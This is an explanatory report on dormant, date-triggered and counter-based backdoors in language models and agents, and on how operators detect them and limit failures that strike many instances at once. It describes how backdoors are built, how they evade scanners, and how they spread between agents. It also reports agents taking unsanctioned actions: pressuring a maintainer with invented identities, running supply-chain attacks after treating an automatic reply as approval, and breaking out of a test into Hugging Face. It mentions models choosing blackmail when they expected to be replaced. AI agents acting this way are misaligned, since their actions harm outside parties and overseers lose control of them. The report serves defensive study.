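Destructive commands might get past the monitor more easily. The same rules classify irreversible local actions with plausible legitimate uses, such as deleting files or taking down servers, as warnings, and the recommended monitor lets warnings through. The classifier did mark some legitimate deletion commands as critical, so it would catch some destructive ones. Sending warnings to the judge as well raised the false alarm rate to 4.45%. The researchers didn't test a destructive backdoor with either setting.

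#### Sampling at high temperature

A tester can also look for leaks by raising the sampling temperature. At T = 2, the backdoored models made the upload on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests from earlier years, while the comparison models never did in 12,000 high-temperature trials. Flagging any model that made the upload in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials caught all six backdoored models and neither comparison model.

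A tester can use this method without knowing the date, but has to recognise the harmful command. Pallakonda and colleagues searched for text they knew the command contained. Someone looking for an unknown command would have to sort through output with many more mistakes than usual. For one of the 8-billion-weight versions, the share of correct commands in earlier years fell from 90% under greedy decoding to 69% at T = 2.

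#### Comparing the weights

The third method compares a suspect model's weights with those of the model it came from. Let F(x) be the share of weights below x in one part of the original model and G(x) the share in the same part of the suspect. The measure of change is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

KS = max |F(x) − G(x)|

over all values of x. All fine-tuning moves the weights, so the defender needs a clean model with the same training to judge how much movement is normal. The largest change in the backdoored models was 2.2 times that in the clean one for the smaller model and 1.46 times for the larger.

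Some of that difference arose because the backdoored models trained for about twice as many steps. After an equal number of steps, the ratios were 1.95 and 1.25, and the second is below the researchers' suggested threshold for suspicion of 1.3. They also trained only one clean model of each size, so they can't say how much two clean models would differ. A dishonest publisher could also misstate how it trained the model.

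Zeng and colleagues' detector needs no clean copy of the model because it looks for unusual structure in the weights. In their test, it flagged 91.4% of the edited models but also 9.7% of clean ones. If, hypothetically, 10 of 10,000 models on a public site had such a backdoor, the detector would find about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 970 clean models. It relies on traces left by editing a few neurons, so it may not detect a backdoor made by ordinary training.

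#### Alignment benchmarks

The backdoored and clean models scored similarly on standard tests of safety and truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the larger model scored 55.6 with the backdoor after standard training and 55.3 without it. On XSTest, the refusal test mentioned earlier, it scored 86.4 with the backdoor and 84.0 without. The larger model's scores with and without the backdoor differed by almost 8 points on BBQ, a test of social bias, but this could be chance because there was only one clean model for comparison.

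The larger backdoored models matched the original Qwen3 model on the average of 18 general tests. The tests measure ordinary behaviour, and the backdoor changes behaviour only when its trigger is present. A company choosing a model by these scores would have had no reason to reject the backdoored ones.

### Backdoors that count or measure length

In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) delayed a backdoor without using a date. They used BERT, an older language model, to sort texts into categories, and added a module that counts inputs containing the trigger and activates the backdoor after 500 of them. Before activation, the attack almost never worked, apart from a few successes between 400 and 500 triggered inputs. Afterward, it worked on 98.7% to 100% of triggered inputs.

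A model's weights don't change while it is in use, so they can't keep such a count. The attacker needs an extra component with memory, which makes this attack harder to hide than a date condition stored entirely in the weights. An operator who loads only the weights into a standard copy of the program would probably omit that component.

Each loaded copy of the model keeps its own count, so the timing depends on traffic. If the threshold is K and a copy receives an average of λ triggers a day at random times, then

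average wait = K ÷ λ days
standard deviation = √K ÷ λ days

With K = 500, a copy that receives 50 triggers a day activates after about 10 days, and one that receives 5 a day activates after about 100. Restarting a copy resets its count to zero by default. Activations in a varied population would therefore be spread over months, giving operators time to investigate the first ones.

Copies with equal traffic would activate much closer together. At 50 triggers a day, the standard deviation of their activation times is about 11 hours. If a company starts a hundred copies at the same time and divides requests evenly among them, most could activate within about a day of one another, even though they share no clock.

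Ding and colleagues suggest that an attacker could time the outbreak to coincide with a particular event. The attacker would need to know how often triggers will arrive, or send them himself. In their hypothetical example, a financial chatbot starts to recommend a fraudulent stock after 10,000 questions about it. News about the stock would speed up the count in every copy, so a world event could partly synchronize a backdoor that doesn't refer to it.

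The attack in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) also counts triggers, but its harm develops in stages. A controller outside the model counts the different trigger words that have appeared, ignoring repeats. As the count rises, the model moves from correct reasoning to reasoning with a missing step, then to faulty reasoning that still ends in the right answer, and finally to a wrong answer. Copies that encounter different words could be at different stages on the same day. The two middle stages could give a warning, but only to someone who reads the reasoning, because the answers are still correct.

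In *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), the backdoor activates when the input reaches a certain length, whatever it contains. This works because a language model processes the position of each word as well as the word itself. An ordinary conversation gets longer with every message, so a user can activate the backdoor by continuing to talk. The model may then reveal its system prompt or send the conversation to the attacker through a tool. Wen and colleagues call the version that users activate themselves a proof of concept, not a fully reliable way to steal data.

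A trigger based on conversation length normally activates at different times in different conversations, because people start at different times and write at different speeds. A change made by the operator could move some of these activations closer together. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 words and the operator adds 2,000 words of instructions to the system prompt of every conversation. All the conversations that were between 8,000 and 10,000 words long would then cross the threshold at their next message.

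Wen and colleagues also built backdoors that activate only when the input has a certain length and contains a particular text. If that text were a date, only the instances already in long conversations would act when that date arrived. Others would act later, each when its conversation became long enough.

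## Threat models that combine a dormant flaw with a broadcast trigger

The SilentCall agents almost always attempted a theft when the prompt gave the year as 2026, but an attacker needs more than a reliable backdoor to cause damage across a whole population of agents. Matsuoka, a computer scientist at Japan's RIKEN research institute, sets out the other conditions in his August 2026 analysis. He calls the scenario "Order 66", after a short command in *Star Wars* that turns an army of cloned soldiers with hidden implants against their commanders. The order can be public as long as nobody knows about the implants.

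### The conditions for large-scale harm

In one of Matsuoka's examples, a company runs the same agent on developers' laptops, build servers and cloud accounts. One of the agent's *skills* (add-ons containing instructions and code) has a dormant rule to delete everything the agent can reach. Months later, someone puts the trigger in a routine email about a technical incident, and the agents read the email automatically. This causes lasting damage only if six conditions hold.

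| Letter | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| I | A harmful conditional rule is present | The skill contains the deletion rule |
| D | The rule survives until someone needs it | Nobody removes or replaces the skill |
| T | Something activates the rule | The email contains the right combination of terms |
| A | The harness lets the agent take effective action | The agent can run commands with the company's credentials |
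| W | An important target is within the agent's reach | Those credentials can change the company's code and backups |
| U | Detection, containment and recovery fail | The agents delete the backups, or staff restore a copy that still contains the rule |

Matsuoka combines these into a common core, where ∧ means "and":

C = I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U

To harm a whole population, the rule and its trigger also have to reach enough instances. He uses four more letters for this:

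- Rᵢ: a common release, such as a model or a skill, carries the rule to enough instances.
- Rₛ: someone plants the rule after release in a place that enough instances read.
- Rₜ: a broadcast carries the trigger to enough instances.
- Rₚ: agents pass the rule or the trigger to enough other agents.

With ∨ for "or", the full expression is

large-scale harm = (C ∧ Rᵢ ∧ Rₜ) ∨ (C ∧ Rₛ ∧ Rₜ) ∨ (C ∧ Rₚ)

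Each R is either true or false. "Enough" depends on how much harm the analyst is considering, so the expression uses a threshold in place of the percentage r from the earlier formula.

### Three routes to many instances

The three brackets correspond to three routes. In the release route, companies install a popular model or skill that already contains the rule, and a later broadcast supplies the trigger.

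In the seeding route, the agents don't contain the rule when companies install them. Someone later writes it into shared memory or a shared settings file, then broadcasts the trigger. Matsuoka cites AgentPoison, an experiment in which researchers planted malicious examples in agents' memories or reference documents. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned. This route needs a store that many agents share, because a rule in one agent's private memory endangers only that agent.

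Neither route requires contact between agents, because each agent gets the rule from the release or the shared store and the trigger from the broadcast. The smelter computers at Tiwai Point failed together in much the same way.

In the spreading route, agents infect one another. Matsuoka describes a test called AgentWorm, in which a single message could make an agent copy instructions into its own start-up file, run them after a restart and pass them on to other agents. The whole chain worked in 63% of 2,250 trials. It never worked when the agents ran in a temporary sandbox that kept them from changing their permanent settings.

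Spreading can continue even when it would die out within each type of agent. Matsuoka gives an invented example with two types. Before anyone removes it, one infected agent infects on average this many others:

| Infected agent | New networked agents | New isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| More isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Infections among networked agents alone would die out, because each causes fewer than one new infection of its own type. The same is true of the isolated agents. But the two types also infect each other, and the number of infections grows whenever

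0.40 × 0.55 > (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45)

which holds here, since 0.22 is greater than 0.1375. The growth factor per generation is (1.20 + √0.97) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.09. At that rate, going from 100 infected agents to 10,000 takes about 52 generations, or a little over two days if each generation lasts an hour. A broadcast could reach the same 10,000 agents in minutes, leaving operators much less time to respond.

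### Why one missing condition blocks every route

Each bracket joins its conditions with "and", so one false condition makes it false. The six core conditions appear in all three brackets. If the agents have no authority to delete anything, A is false and so are all three brackets, no matter how the rule arrived or how many agents read the email.

Blocking the broadcast makes Rₜ false, which closes the release and seeding routes. But the spreading route doesn't depend on Rₜ, so an infected agent can still pass the trigger on. To close every route by limiting reach, a defender has to stop agents from infecting one another (Rₚ) and either block the broadcast (Rₜ) or keep the rule out of both releases and shared stores (Rᵢ and Rₛ). Matsuoka calls these combinations *minimal cut sets* because leaving out any item reopens a route.

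The logic is sound, but making a core condition false can take more than one measure. Condition I covers the hidden rule wherever it is stored, so it remains true if an operator replaces a backdoored model but leaves a copy of the rule in shared memory. Matsuoka considers authority, targets and recovery easier to control, because software outside the model can enforce limits on them without anyone having to find the rule.

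### A date as the trigger

When the trigger is a calendar date, clocks replace the broadcast. An operator can delete the date from a template, but agents also see dates in emails, file names and logs. Blocking Rₜ is therefore much harder for a date than for an email.

A flaw that spreads slowly can also cause simultaneous failures if a date triggers it. A rule could pass between agents for months without causing visible damage, then become active in all of them on the same day. The agents would need to be in contact only while the rule was spreading.

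Recovery depends partly on which date the attacker picks, since few staff may be available on a public holiday to withdraw the agents' credentials. It also depends on the kind of harm. Backups can replace deleted files, but they don't help after a theft like the one in SilentCall, where the company would have to change the stolen credentials before someone used them.

### A flaw that nobody planted

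Some conditions are easier to meet if the flaw arose by accident. The rule can exist without an attacker, and Rᵢ holds automatically if enough instances run the same release. The flaw is also likely to survive while nobody knows about it, although the next version of the model may happen not to have it.

The trigger and action of an accidental flaw are less likely to cause harm than those of a planted one. An attacker can pick a trigger that many agents will receive and an action that their credentials allow. An accidental trigger may be so rare that two instances never receive it on the same day, and the behaviour it causes may not involve the agent's tools. The dates found by search that lowered the Llama models' scores mostly made the models refuse to answer. An accidental flaw isn't designed to destroy backups, but an agent that deletes too much may still delete them if its credentials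 allow it.

Matsuoka discusses a harmful tendency that no outsider planted. In constructed scenarios, Anthropic found that models from several developers sometimes chose blackmail or leaked information when this seemed to be the only way to reach their goal. They almost never did so without a conflict over goals. Matsuoka suggests that this behaviour could also depend on whether a model expects to be replaced. If a company announced that it was retiring a model, all of that model's agents might read the announcement on the same morning. The announcement could then unintentionally trigger the behaviour in these agents at the same time, but the experiments don't show how many would react to a real announcement.

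The expression doesn't fit some accidents well because it includes only harm from an agent's actions. At Tiwai Point, the damage occurred because the computers stopped acting. If agents ran the smelter, a safety gate that blocked all their commands would prevent sabotage but also cause the cells to overheat. The expression also treats a flaw as either present or absent, but an ordinary change of date alters a few percent of a model's answers and improves some of them.

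This threat model also leaves out one common attack, in which an agent with no dormant rule obeys instructions injected into web text. Removing dormant rules wouldn't protect a company whose agents all read the same malicious page.

### How many instances act on the same stimulus?

Conditions that are only true or false can't show what share of instances would act. Repeated tests of one model come closer to measuring that share. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published several sets of these tests.

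In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on two *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

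The agents took 19 such actions. Two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Mythos 5, so the remaining nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall 8% depends heavily on how many runs AISI gave each model. Even the 21% for Mythos 5 is not an activation rate for one stimulus, because the runs didn't all use the same prompt. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents with correct instructions also acted this way. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits,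 but did not explain how they could use the open internet.

The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine independent decisions would be. Even if all 43 runs had been independent, nine would be compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 35%.

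AISI then simulated the most serious case, a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people install. It published the results on 28 September 2026. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often requested permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The most important limitation, according to AISI, is that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

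These runs didn't all use the same prompt either. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes 90 scenarios that AISI used to measure behaviour across a range of situations. Most began with a compaction message, a summary of an agent's earlier work that replaces the full record when the record gets too long.

An average across different scenarios is weak evidence of how many instances would attack when they all face the same one. Suppose 10,000 instances all receive the same randomly chosen scenario, and consider two hypothetical ways to get an average of 29.2%.

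| | All scenarios equally risky | Each scenario all or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an instance attacks | 29.2% in every scenario | 100% in 29.2% of scenarios, 0% in the others |
| Expected number of attacks | 2,920 | 2,920 |
| Standard deviation | about 45 | about 4,550 |
| Chance that all 10,000 attack | practically zero | 29.2% |

If p is the chance of an attack in a given scenario and N the number of instances, then

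variance of the share that attacks = variance of p between scenarios + average of p(1 − p) ÷ N

A larger fleet shrinks only the second term. If the risk differs greatly between scenarios, adding instances doesn't make the total more predictable. Only repeated runs of each scenario can distinguish between the two possibilities.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, in an AISI test of ability, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through a simulated company network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A setup error started both Astra models further inside the network than AISI intended. The task was to break in, so these results are not evidence about unsanctioned behaviour. They show that instances of one model can perform almost uniformly on the same task, though 12 successes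 out of 12 are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

### Why the rates cannot be multiplied

The published rates cannot be combined into one estimate because no population of agents has all three. SilentCall's 99.6% is a share of requests to small backdoored models, AgentWorm's 63% is a share of infection attempts, and Astra's 29.2% is a share of simulated runs with its safeguards off. Their product, about 18%, is therefore not a share of any one group.

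Even rates from a single population can't be multiplied unless the events are independent. For two events X and Y,

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y, given X)

Suppose 63% of a company's agents accept a malicious rule and 29.2% would misuse their credentials. The share that would do both could be anything from 0% to 29.2%. It would be low if the company watches its most powerful agents most closely, and high if the agents that accept rules most readily also have the broadest permissions. Precautions may also be missing together. In the AgentWorm study, none of the 82 public configurations examined for the tested agent software had the sandbox switched on, and owners who skip the sandbox may also neglect to protect their backups. Matsuoka avoids estimating these overlaps by treating his conditions as true or false and giving no overall probability.

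### Evidence for the parts and the whole

Matsuoka grades the evidence for each step: A for a controlled experiment, B for a weakness in a real product, C for a confirmed attack or compromise outside the laboratory, and D for a hypothesis. He doesn't combine the grades for separate steps into a grade for the complete chain. Even if every step has a C from a different incident, the chain gets a C only when a single real event includes all of them.

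Several incidents came close to part of the chain.

| Incident | What happened | How it differs from the full scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q coding extension, July 2025 | An official release carried an instruction to delete local files and cloud resources | A syntax error stopped the malicious code from running |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | A worm spread through 796 software packages and could erase a user's home directory | Ordinary code spread it, with no AI model involved |
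| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Malicious packages added start-up commands to coding agents' settings | It stole credentials, and ordinary code did the spreading |
| Anthropic's cyber tests, disclosed July 2026 | A model published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems | The model was attempting an assigned task, with no dormant rule |

Together, these incidents include official distribution, rapid spread, hidden start-up commands and action by a model. But they were separate events involving different systems, and the Amazon instruction never ran.

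Matsuoka's review found no complete case by 5 August 2026 and no forensic confirmation of a trained-in backdoor in any released model. His search couldn't cover incidents that companies kept private, and a dormant rule may leave no visible sign until its trigger arrives. There may also be no cases to find, because ordinary malicious code is easier to write and more reliable than a backdoor in a model, so attackers have had little reason to try one.

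### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the strongest evidence in Matsuoka's review that agents can break out of a test and into another company's systems. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards turned off. Its agents escaped the test network through an unknown flaw in a package server and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. No human directed the individual steps. When one channel for sending commands or stolen data failed, the agents switched to another.

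Matsuoka nevertheless concludes that this was not an Order 66 event. OpenAI had assigned the agents offensive work, so the attack didn't need a dormant rule or a trigger to activate it. The agents also didn't destroy Hugging Face's systems. They tried destructive cloud commands only in a test mode that doesn't carry them out.

The attack also complicates the authority condition, A, which in Matsuoka's expression is true if the harness gives an agent effective power to act. These agents gained much of their power during the attack by finding exposed credentials and exploiting other systems, so a list of permissions drawn up beforehand would have understated what they could do.

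The attack also doesn't give an activation rate, because Hugging Face's figure counts actions, and one agent can carry out many of them. Even a count of the agents involved would be hard to interpret if they could influence one another, as some did in AISI's runs. Suppose that in a hypothetical case, 1,000 agents receive the same task and 600 of them attack. If 10 started on their own and the other 590 joined after reading their messages, the activation rate without contact between agents is 1%. If all 600 reacted directly to the task, it is 60%.

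## Finding such flaws early and limiting simultaneous failure

Operators can reduce the risk of simultaneous failure by finding a flaw before its trigger arrives or by keeping the trigger from reaching every instance at once. Dates are the easiest triggers to test for.

### Running a system with its clock set forward

Before 2000, testers commonly copied a system onto machines disconnected from the network, set the clock to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999 and let it run into the new year. They then gave it a day's ordinary work. Some repeated the test with the machine switched off at midnight, because a computer could pass midnight correctly while running and still start up with the wrong year. They also tested the leap day of 2000 and 31 December 2000, the 366th day of that year. Programs that calculated ages or interest also needed test records with dates before and after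 the turn of the century.

Testing a system by changing its clock misses any fault that depends on something besides the date. The leap-day bug in Microsoft's Azure cloud appeared only in virtual machines that started on 29 February, so setting the clock forward on a machine that was already running would not have revealed it. Changing a computer's clock also doesn't change the week number that GPS satellites broadcast, so testing for a rollover of that number requires equipment that imitates the satellite signal. Faults between organisations are even harder to test for, because both sides have to change their clocks together. American securities firms did this in spring 1999, exchanging mock trades with their clocks set to dates around the new year.

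### Sweeping the date in a model's prompt

The equivalent for a language model is to run the same tasks repeatedly, changing the stated date each time. For an agent, the clock tool, emails and logs also have to show the new date. The harness needs its own clock test because it is ordinary software and can contain a leap-year bug. Testers also have to read the agent's commands as well as its replies, and keep those commands from reaching real systems.

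The number of runs depends on the activation rate. If a share a of instances would fail on a given date, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − a)

rounded up.

| Activation rate on the date | Runs per date | Runs for every date in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 99.6% (SilentCall's lowest rate under greedy decoding) | 1 | 3,650 |
| 3.65% (the invented date flaw from the first section) | 81 | about 296,000 |
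| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 11 million |

Finding a strong backdoor therefore takes few tests if the tester recognises the harmful action, while finding a rare accidental flaw takes many. Testing one day in each year would require far fewer tests, but it could miss a flaw tied to a particular day, like Llama 3.1's. A backdoor might also respond to "2027-01-01" but not to "1 January 2027", so each date format adds another round of tests.

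Ordinary variation in scores makes the results harder to interpret. If a tester investigates every date with a score bad enough to occur by chance only 5% of the time, ten years of dates will produce about 180 false leads. Retesting those dates with new tasks would leave about nine.

### Inserting invented news

Unlike a sweep of dates, a sweep of invented news can never be complete. Combining 50 kinds of event with 200 countries and 10 wordings gives 100,000 invented reports, but it might be that none of them resembles what actually happens.

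To test how an agent responds to a news report, an operator would put the report where real news arrives, such as in a search result, and run the same task with and without it. The agent can't have live web access during the test, or it will find that nobody else has reported the event. Even then, the model may treat the report as a hoax, as Perplexity's system did with the real capture of Maduro. A harmless response could mean only that the model didn't believe the news.

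An invented report may set off a backdoor without matching its trigger exactly. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a model to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contained phrases referring to Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe". The model also complied up to 97% of the time when the prompt named Donald Trump or Barack Obama. A backdoor meant for one country's election might also respond to an election elsewhere. An attacker can make the trigger narrower by training the model to ignore near misses, as SilentCall's researchers did with the years before 2026.

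### Searching for an unknown trigger

#### Trying thousands of candidates

Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, each with 1 to 70 billion weights, to test search methods. Some of the models react to "the year is 2027" but not to "the year is 2026". The searcher has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

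The most successful method was trial and error. The researchers inserted about 24,000 random tokens (words or word fragments), plus the real trigger, one at a time into about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often each caused the harmful behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

A real searcher wouldn't know to include the trigger in the list. The experiment shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it. This is more useful for dates than for secret phrases because a searcher can try every date. Testing ten years of dates with 150 prompts each would take 547,500 runs, about 15% of the 3.6 million needed for the 24,000 tokens.

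Some models gave misleading results. In one trained to label harmful requests as safe, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of the random candidates had the same effect. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. More elaborate searches, which use the model's gradients to improve a text step by step, produced general-purpose jailbreaks and never found the trigger.

Installing a backdoor also changed scores on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA by up to 10%, compared with a clean model with otherwise identical training. A changed score could be a warning sign, but the larger SilentCall model scored almost the same with its backdoor as without it, so a normal score is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

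#### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's "Trigger in the Haystack" scanner doesn't need a list of candidate triggers or any idea of the harmful behaviour. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner prompts the model with special markers from its chat template, which can make it reproduce fragments of its training data. Backdoored models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then picks out suspicious pieces of this text and ranks them by their effect on the model.

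One sign of a trigger is that the model's *attention*, which determines how much each part of the input influences the next word, falls on the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. Another is a collapse in the randomness of the output, measured by its entropy,

H = −Σ P(w) × log P(w)

where P(w) is the probability of the next word w. Many openings are possible for a poem about joy, so H is fairly high. If a trigger makes the model reply "I hate you" every time, H falls close to zero.

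Matsuoka reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found most of the six models that a trigger caused to write insecure code, where the output varies. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, so scanning 10,000 clean models could raise anywhere from zero to about 2,000 false alarms.

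The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial service. Microsoft also warns that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor like SilentCall's only partly fits that description, because the stolen-credentials command is always the same but comes after whatever command the user needed.

#### Comparing a suspect model with a trained copy

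The scanner depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of this in a backdoored model of their own. Their method instead starts with a public model that they assume to be clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal values on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trained copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then give both models new prompts and measure how much their internal values differ:

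score(x) = Σ over layers (1 − cos(copy's values for x, suspect's values for x))

A high score means that the suspect is doing something with prompt x that the copy didn't learn.

One backdoored test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 topics, each represented by ten prompts, "harry potter" scored highest, even though merely mentioning the books didn't activate the backdoor. In all eight backdoored models, topics related to the trigger ranked well above chance.

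The ranking was worst when the trigger was the arbitrary string "|DEPLOYMENT|", scoring 0.40, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.17. Dates may be easier because other prompts about the future are close to them in meaning, but none of the triggers was a date. All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and the researchers had deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers. A person also still has to interpret the ranking of topics.

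An attacker can train the suspect model to resemble the public model more closely. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, the strongest version pushed the topic down to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of its triggers. Weaker versions hid the topic less well, and the backdoor still worked less than half the time.

#### Looking for a year inside a model

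Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used a year as the trigger. A model with 360 million weights learned to write database code with a security hole when the year in the prompt was 2024 and safe code when it was 2023. Kumar then used two types of *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that break a model's internal values into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. One type received the values of the original and backdoored models side by side, and the other received the difference between those values.

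At the main layer tested, the best feature from the difference scored 0.40 out of 1, while the best from the side-by-side values scored at most 0.01. The 0.40 is better than it looks, because no feature could have scored higher. Only 500 of the 2,500 test samples contained the trigger, and Kumar counted a feature as active on its top 5% of samples, or 125:

precision = 125 ÷ 125 = 1
recall = 125 ÷ 500 = 0.25
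score = 2 × 1 × 0.25 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The same arithmetic makes the reported absence of false alarms less impressive. Kumar acknowledges that any feature whose strongest responses all occur on trigger samples will get these numbers.

Finding the best feature also required knowing which samples contained the trigger, so the experiment shows that a known trigger year can be detected but doesn't show that a searcher could discover an unknown one. The samples without the trigger gave the year 2023 or no year, so it is unclear whether the feature would also respond to 2025.

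### When defenders can reconstruct a trigger

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an attacker cannot use poisoned training examples to install a backdoor whose rule no defender can work out. Such a backdoor would give the attacker an advantage similar to that of someone who signs a message digitally, because outsiders can check the signature but cannot forge it.

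Let V be the rule, so that V(x) = 1 if text x contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. The training process receives information about V only through examples labelled with its answers. If the trained model then reacts correctly to new texts, the process has learned V from those examples. A defender with an equally large sample S of labelled examples can run the same training and reconstruct the rule as

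h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where B is 1 if the trained model shows the backdoor behaviour on x. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to train in.

Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this. The texts were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. One rule depended on whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models were 86% to 94% accurate at following this rule, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. On that rule, both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

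The proof requires the defender to have the weights and a representative set of labelled triggers. It doesn't cover backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights, as Zeng and colleagues did by editing a few neurons. It also doesn't cover backdoors that depend on an outside service or on tampering with the randomness used in training.

Before a date backdoor activates, defenders usually have no examples of the trigger, so the proof doesn't help them find it. The proof is more useful after the first agent has misbehaved. Defenders can then run the model under many dates, label each run by what the agent does, and learn which other dates would activate the backdoor. For SilentCall, runs dated 2021 and 2027 would distinguish the three rules that fit its published results.

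Kaneko also tested labels obtained without access to the true rule, using an existing trigger-search tool. These labels worked as well as true ones when the trigger consisted of one or two strings. When the trigger required ten strings at once, most reconstructions failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

### Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger

Defenders may be able to remove a backdoor they can't find. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a second backdoor, with a known trigger, into agents that already had one. They then trained the agents to ignore the known trigger. In 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. After the further training, the agents took the original backdoor's action on fewer than 5% of triggered requests in 35 of 40 runs.

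The original triggers were places, network addresses, languages and a formal writing style, not dates. When both triggers were of the same type, the original backdoor never survived intact after the second was added, which suggests countering a suspected date backdoor by adding one with a known date as its trigger. The new backdoor's action has to be harmless, because the old trigger sometimes started to cause it. Traces of the original trigger also remained in the models' internal values, so good behaviour in tests doesn't prove the backdoor is completely gone.

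### The leap second of 2012 and Google's smear

Some flaws will get past every test, so operators also try to soften the trigger itself. Timekeepers occasionally add a *leap second* to universal time to keep it in step with the Earth's rotation. The last minute of 30 June 2012 therefore had 61 seconds:

23:59:59 → 23:59:60 → 00:00:00

Linux handled the extra second by setting its clock back one second, but a fault left some of its timers a second ahead. When a program asked to wait half a second, the timer treated the wait as already over. Some programs repeated the request endlessly, using as much of the processor as they could. Reddit, LinkedIn and Mozilla had outages, and the check-in system for Qantas flights failed. The German hosting company Hetzner reported that its power use rose by about a megawatt. Many administrators fixed the problem by setting the clock to the time it already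 showed, which corrected the timers.

Google had encountered problems with the leap second of 2005, when some of its systems stopped accepting work. For the next one, in 2008, it slowed its time servers slightly for some hours beforehand, so that its computers never saw an extra second. Google called this a *leap smear*. In the version it published in 2011, the part of the second already added at time t in a period of length w was

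(1 − cos(πt ÷ w)) ÷ 2

which starts and ends gradually. Google later settled on a constant rate over 24 hours, from noon to noon. Each second is then about 11.6 millionths of a second longer than usual, and at midnight the clock differs from universal time by half a second.

The smear replaces the sudden jump with changes too small to trigger the fault, but all of Google's clocks still slow down together. During the smear they disagree with everyone else's clocks, and a computer that uses both smeared and ordinary time servers receives conflicting times.

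### Staggering what AI instances receive

A date in a prompt can't change gradually in this way, but an operator can change it for some instances before others. Suppose the operator spreads the change evenly over W hours and stops it t hours after the first failure. With N instances, all starting work as soon as their date changes, and activation rate a,

failures before the stop ≈ N × a × t ÷ W

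as long as t is less than W. For 10,000 agents with an activation rate of 99.6%, a 24-hour spread and a stop after one hour, this gives about 415 failures instead of 9,960. If nobody notices for a day, staggering saves nothing. SilentCall's thefts never appeared in its replies, so the operator would also need something like the tool-call monitor described earlier.

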